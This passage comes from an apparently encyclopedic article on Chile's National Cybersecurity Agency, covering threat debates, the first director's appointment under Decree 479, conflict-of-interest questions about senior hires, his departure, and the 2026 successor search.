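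He gives three reasons. Attacks in distant conflicts can spread, as NotPetya did in 2017 when malware aimed at Ukraine damaged companies in many countries. States also enter foreign networks and wait, as in the operation known as Volt Typhoon, where a state actor quietly gained access to American energy, water and transport networks that it could use for sabotage in a future conflict. Finally, infrastructure can become a source of political pressure, especially the submarine cables that carry more than 99% of international data traffic. Amigo proposes regular national crisis exercises, security reviews of technology suppliers in sensitive sectors, better intelligence and faster information sharing between ministries.

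Álvarez's speech instead emphasized legal duties, prevention, training and everyday habits, and he said little about hostile states. His evidence came from incident reports, which are bound to contain many stolen passwords and few cases of patient espionage, because victims can report only what they notice. The reports therefore cannot show that the threats Amigo describes are minor. However, Amigo cites no such intrusion in Chile, and better password security would also hinder spies.

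The OIV list already does part of what Amigo wants by identifying the organisations Chile most needs to protect, but it doesn't show which attackers to prepare for first. Amigo names three dangers but doesn't rank them or estimate what it would cost to deal with each. An agency with 44 staff would need both the ranking and the estimates.

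## Terms of appointment, departure and later roles

Álvarez became director without competing for the job. The Framework Law places the post in Chile's Senior Public Management system (Alta Dirección Pública, ADP), which fills senior public service posts through open competitions, but it let the president choose the first director directly for up to a year. By the end of March 2026, someone else was running the agency.

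### The Senior Public Management system

CEGEP's *Boletín Agenda Pública N° 18* (2026), a Universidad de Valparaíso bulletin, describes the ADP system as a hybrid of merit and political confidence. Candidates are selected mainly on merit, but their appointment and any dismissal depend on political confidence. The tension between the two becomes more obvious each time the government changes.

Servicio Civil's *Director Nacional Agencia Nacional de Ciberseguridad*, the job profile for ANCI's next director, gives average results for each round of selection. About 90% of candidates meet the legal requirements, 12% pass a CV review, and 5% reach the final interviews after consultants assess their skills. The president or the head of the service must then choose from a shortlist, but can ask for more names from the same competition.

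Appointments last three years, and the appointing authority can renew them twice. It can also remove an appointee early by withdrawing its confidence, so the competition limits who can be appointed more than it protects appointees from dismissal.

The process is fairly quick. Servicio Civil's *Cuenta Publica SC 2026* (2026) reports 342 calls for applications in 2025, an average length of 78 days, and a fall in the share of competitions declared void.

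### Decree 479

Boric signed the decree appointing Álvarez on 20 December 2024. According to the text in the Diario Oficial, a transitional article of the Framework Law provided the exemption. The first director could take office immediately and serve up to a year while the ordinary competition took place, but could not enter the first competition for the post.

There was a practical case for the exemption, because ANCI's management posts did not legally exist until 1 January 2025, the day it opened, and the agency needed someone who could sign its rules and agreements. The ban on competing prevented the president's choice from using a year in office as an advantage in the competition. It also meant that Álvarez could not stay on by winning that competition, however good his record.

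The decree required him to start on 1 January 2025, without waiting for the paperwork to be completed, on the stated grounds of the urgent needs of the service. It was published in the official gazette on 11 March 2025, more than two months after he began running the agency.

### Questions about the senior appointments

ANCI's other senior managers did have to compete for their posts. On 24 April 2025, the agency asked Servicio Civil to start the competitions for its second tier, according to a resolution Álvarez signed that December (ANCI, 2025).

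Servicio Civil (2026) told CIPER that the selection committee for these competitions has one member from the ADP Council, one from the ministry and one representing the head of the service. The head of the service then chooses from the shortlist. By law, the head also appoints the representative, so Álvarez's post gave him a role in both forming the committee and making the final choice.

CIPER asked about two of the resulting appointments. Michelle Bordachar became deputy director with a final score of 6.4, the highest on the shortlist; the others scored 6.0, 6.0 and 5.9, according to Servicio Civil's *Antecedentes candidato nombrado y candidatos nominados*. A lawyer, she had worked at Derechos Digitales from 2020 to 2022, at the technology-law centre from 2020 to 2024, and on the government's cybersecurity staff since August 2022.

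Cristian Bravo Lillo, whom CIPER called Cristian Lillo, became head of the national CSIRT. He had led the government's response team before ANCI existed. Servicio Civil's record of his selection process lists a computer engineering degree and a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University.

CIPER told ANCI it had confirmed two things about Bordachar's appointment. The Comptroller General's office, which checks the legality of such decrees, had not yet cleared it, and three complaints about irregularities in the competition were still open. CIPER then asked:

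- who had represented ANCI on the selection committees for the deputy director's post and one other
- whether that official had declared a conflict of interest
- whether Álvarez had recused himself from the competitions that Bordachar and Bravo Lillo won
- whether anyone checked for conflicts before choosing a representative

In its reply, ANCI said that Álvarez had abstained from the competitions for deputy director and head of the legal division because of grounds for recusal involving at least two shortlisted candidates. It did not name them or say what the grounds were. Servicio Civil confirmed that he had formally withdrawn from the deputy director competition and that the shortlist had gone to his legal substitute to decide. CIPER had not asked Servicio Civil about the legal division competition, so ANCI is the only source for that abstention.

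He did not withdraw from the CSIRT competition. ANCI said that none of the grounds in the law on administrative procedure applied, and that he had no legal substitute because this was the agency's first permanent appointment through the ADP system. The lack of a substitute would not have removed a duty to withdraw, since, as Servicio Civil described the rule, an official with a conflict passes the matter to a superior. Servicio Civil recorded no recusal in that competition and did not suggest that there should have been one.

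ANCI refused to name its representative on the committees or release any recusal documents, on the grounds that competition files are confidential. It said that no specific rule required a check for conflicts, but that its legal division had reviewed the choice of representative and raised no objection.

In her own reply, published by CIPER, Bordachar said that she and the representative were colleagues with a good working relationship and that nothing had compromised the committee's impartiality. The representative's marks counted for a third of the final score, and outside consultants had already cut 202 applicants to 12. She also argued that an agency's representative will usually know the internal candidates, because the role requires knowing the agency's needs well.

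That is a reasonable point about the system, but it doesn't settle whether this committee was impartial. Bordachar added that if one member's marks were biased, they would differ from the other two members' marks. Servicio Civil's public record gives only the final scores, so outsiders cannot check for such a difference.

CIPER also questioned whether she had the three years' experience managing or coordinating teams that the post required. She said two outside consultancies had accepted her experience in separate competitions, and that she had sent certificates from her employers to the Comptroller General's office.

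These replies contain no finding of irregularity by any authority. Bordachar said Servicio Civil had already dismissed one complaint, and ANCI said it had received none about her competition. ANCI also said the Comptroller General's office had not yet cleared any of its ADP appointments and that the wait was normal. Álvarez's own decree had taken more than two months to appear in the official gazette, so the delay alone is weak evidence of a problem.

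### Leaving the agency

Álvarez was still director on 31 December 2025, when he signed ANCI's *Establece orden de subrogación para los cargos que indica* (2025), a resolution on who would stand in for absent managers. If his one-year term is counted from 1 January, this was its last day. The resolution cites Decree 479 as the basis of his appointment and mentions no extension.

It arranges cover for the deputy director and the four division heads, but not for the director. The deputy takes over when the director is absent, according to Servicio Civil's profile for the deputy's post, *Subdirector o Subdirectora Nacional* (2025).

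The exact date of his departure is unknown, but he left between 31 December 2025 and 30 March 2026, and probably after 12 January if ANCI kept its website menu up to date. The menu still listed a "Director" when the latest news item was from 12 January. By 30 March, it listed a "Directora Nacional (s)", a female acting director. A copy of the site saved on 13 February also listed a "Director", but it has fewer news items than the January version, so it was probably already out of date.

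No resignation or decree extending or ending his appointment has been found. The one-year limit could explain his departure, but if he stayed into January, the legal basis is unclear. A new government took office on 11 March 2026, during the period in which he left, but no known record links his departure to the change of government.

As deputy, Bordachar was the obvious successor. ANCI (2026) calls her acting national director in a notice of 8 October 2026 about a technology summit, and she was probably also the woman listed in March. But on 27 May, Juan Ignacio Alarcón Santander signed Diario Oficial's *Aprueba y da inicio a la consulta pública de la normativa* (2026) as acting director. He was probably covering a temporary absence, since ANCI still listed a woman as acting director in late June.

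The document Alarcón signed opened a 30-day public consultation on basic cybersecurity standards that would be compulsory for organisations under the Framework Law. The agency was therefore still making rules without a permanent director.

### The search for a successor

The ADP Council approved the profile for the next director on 14 May 2026, more than four months after Álvarez's year ended. The law had provided for a competition during that year, but either none was held or it did not produce a director. If the 2026 competition was the first, the law barred Álvarez from entering it.

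Candidates must have spent at least five of the last fifteen years as a director, manager or unit head in information technology or cybersecurity. They also need a professional degree and six or eight years of professional experience, depending on the length of the degree. A lawyer could qualify, but candidates earn extra credit for designing and running software projects, which favours those with a technical background. The job pays about 8 million pesos a month after deductions.

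The profile lists 40 staff and a budget of about 4.8 billion pesos for the agency. Álvarez had counted 44 staff in 2025. The two counts may have been made differently, but there is no sign in them that the agency had gained the extra staff he wanted.

The new director must lead work on a national cybersecurity strategy in line with Chile's security objectives and organise regular national crisis exercises, both of which Amigo had called for. A national assessment of weaknesses in public bodies and essential services is also planned, and could show how far organisations comply with the law in practice.

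Another task is to seek money from regional governments for local security projects, so that protection is not concentrated in Santiago. This could help the smaller public bodies that ANCI left off its list of OIVs.

The profile also calls for an integrity system covering the agency's work on rules, inspections and penalties, with stronger internal controls and traceable decisions. The stated aim is to protect public trust, and the profile does not refer to any particular case.

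The competition had apparently not produced a new director by 8 October, when Bordachar was still acting director. The council had approved the profile almost five months earlier. Competitions in 2025 took 78 days on average, but the two periods are not directly comparable because the council approves a profile before the call for applications.

### Academic and public roles since leaving

Little is on record about what Álvarez has done since he left ANCI, and there is no record of a new public post. The Universidad de Chile lists him among its academics, but this does not show that he has returned to teaching. He may have kept his university position throughout, because ADP rules generally forbid other paid work but make an exception for teaching. He had combined academic work with public office before, as coordinator.
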